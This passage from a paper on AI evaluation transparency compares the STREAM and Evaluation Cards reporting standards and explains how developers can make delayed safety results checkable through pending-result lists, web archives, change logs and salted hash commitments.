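Independent confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. These gaps mostly reflected general differences in testing practice and weren't proof of false claims, but they suggest that the disagreement in the invented example above would not be unusual. Michael Riegler led the Simula analysis and is also an author of this paper, so the two aren't completely separate sources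 of criticism.

### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and then proposed STREAM, a checklist for developers reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 items, some of them alternatives. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards, which are meant for readers, use software to gather what is already public about a result and flag what is missing, so developers don't have to fill in another form.

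| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 635 benchmarks of many kinds |
| How the test ran | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of runs and margin of error | Basic settings; for tests of AI agents, also the plan and limits of the test |
| What the result means | Which scores would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and how human experts perform | What the benchmark measures, its limitations and its intended uses |
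| Independent checks | A statement from a third party that has seen details too sensitive to publish | Who reported each score, and whether other reports disagree |
| Timing | How long staff had to interpret the results before release | A link to a plan registered before the test |

STREAM is more useful than Evaluation Cards for judging a developer's safety case, because its criteria cover the details that would settle a disputed result. Evaluation Cards can reveal a disagreement between organisations that no single report would show. Both cover only a report's contents, so a developer could satisfy either with a late report.

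Developers do not normally meet either set of requests. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. At least one report partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. No developer gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. In the much larger collection behind Evaluation Cards, the field for a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

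Asking a developer to publish one example question from a private test is a modest request. Anthropic described one private test of Opus 4 as 33 questions covering knowledge of biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated planning. One example, with the dangerous details removed, would have helped them a good deal without giving away the test.

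### Making a deferred report checkable

A developer that delays publishing some results can take four easy steps at launch to let outsiders check whether it kept its word. It can list the pending results, allow others to archive its pages, keep a change log, and publish a hash commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of the unpublished document.

#### A list of pending results

The list should name each result and say when the test finished, why the result is late and when it will appear. An invented list for a model launched on 1 September might look like this:

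| Pending result | Status of the test | Reason for delay | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of two browser flaws | Finished 20 August | The browser's maker is preparing a fix | After the fix, or 18 November at the latest |
| Outside report on sabotage | Evaluator has had access since 25 August | The evaluator needs more time | 1 October |
| Harmless requests blocked in ordinary use | Begins at launch | Requires real users | 15 October |

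On 2 October, anyone could see whether the outside report was late. A promise to "share more soon" would give them nothing to count.

Anthropic already keeps something similar for software flaws that its models find. Its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 findings on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Before the company contacts a program's maintainer, an entry contains little more than a date and a fingerprint. Anthropic adds its severity estimate after reporting the flaw to the maintainer, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label, so the company cannot quietly drop a finding.

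Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, used the ledger to count ten unpublished findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and 168 more that would soon reach it. He also pointed out that the policy mentions a 45-day wait after a fix, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, so it isn't clear that the ten were overdue. Listing a separate due date for each entry would avoid this ambiguity.

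#### Archived copies

A list is less useful if the developer can edit it unnoticed, so someone else needs to keep a copy. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a public mailing list on software security on 23 May 2026, quoted the dashboard's figures of 1,596 flaws disclosed by Anthropic in 281 projects. By November the live page showed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, but the earlier figures were still available in the message.

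Public web archives do the same job more systematically. A copy saved on 8 April would have shown what Meta's launch post for Muse Spark originally said about its safety report. An archived copy proves only what a page contained when someone saved it, so it has to be made early. Developers can help by letting archives copy their pages and by submitting those pages on launch day.

#### A change log

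Readers can find a change to a system card by comparing archived copies, and a change log can give the reason for it. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded that it had removed a quotation attributed to that model that came from Claude Opus 4.6. Without that entry, a reader comparing the two copies would have noticed the missing quotation but might have suspected that Anthropic found it embarrassing.

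The developer writes its own log and can leave things out, so the log is best used together with a comparison of saved copies. OpenAI's log for the GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, records when the company added two more models, but only comparing saved copies could confirm that nothing else changed.

#### A hash commitment

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or create two different files with the same string.

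Suppose a model completes 31% of the tasks in a sensitive test, and the developer can't safely publish the score until December. It would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the result in a file, together with the test's name, the date and the model version.
2. It generates a long random value, for example 128 random bits, and adds it to the file.
3. It runs the whole file through a standard function such as SHA-3-256, then publishes the resulting hash and the function's name at launch.
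4. It stores the file, keeping the random value secret.
5. In December it publishes the complete file. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the result with the hash from launch.

If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't changed the file since launch. Changing the score from 31% to 13%, for example, would have produced a different hash.

The random value prevents people from working out the result early by testing guesses. Without it, someone who knew the file's format could hash 101 versions, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, in less than a second. The version that matched the published hash would reveal the score. With 128 random bits in the file, each of those 101 guesses has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, far too many to try.

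A matching hash doesn't prove that the result is true, because a developer can commit to an invented score as easily as to a real one. It also doesn't prove that the file is complete, because readers can't tell from a hash whether the developer left out a test. The developer could even publish hashes of two files, one flattering and one unflattering, and later reveal only the flattering one. A numbered list of pending results makes this harder, since readers can ask why one of the hashes still has no file.

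Anthropic used hashes for undisclosed findings from Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported on 7 April that maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. The researchers published SHA-3 hashes of documents about some of the rest, including attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptographic software. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which would be 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April.

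Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty". They don't mention a random value when they explain the hashes. This matters less for a long technical document than for a single score, because an outsider would have to guess every word of the document to match its hash. The hashes covered flaws in other people's software, but the same method would work for the results of Anthropic's own safety tests.

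The dashboard extends the method to thousands of findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each hashed file includes the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings at the time. When Anthropic publishes a file, anyone can download it and check its hash. If the outside security firm has since changed its rating, the page shows both the old and new ratings.

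The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic acknowledges that an entry's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date only if someone outside the company saw the hash by then, so checking the date depends on somebody having saved a copy of the page.
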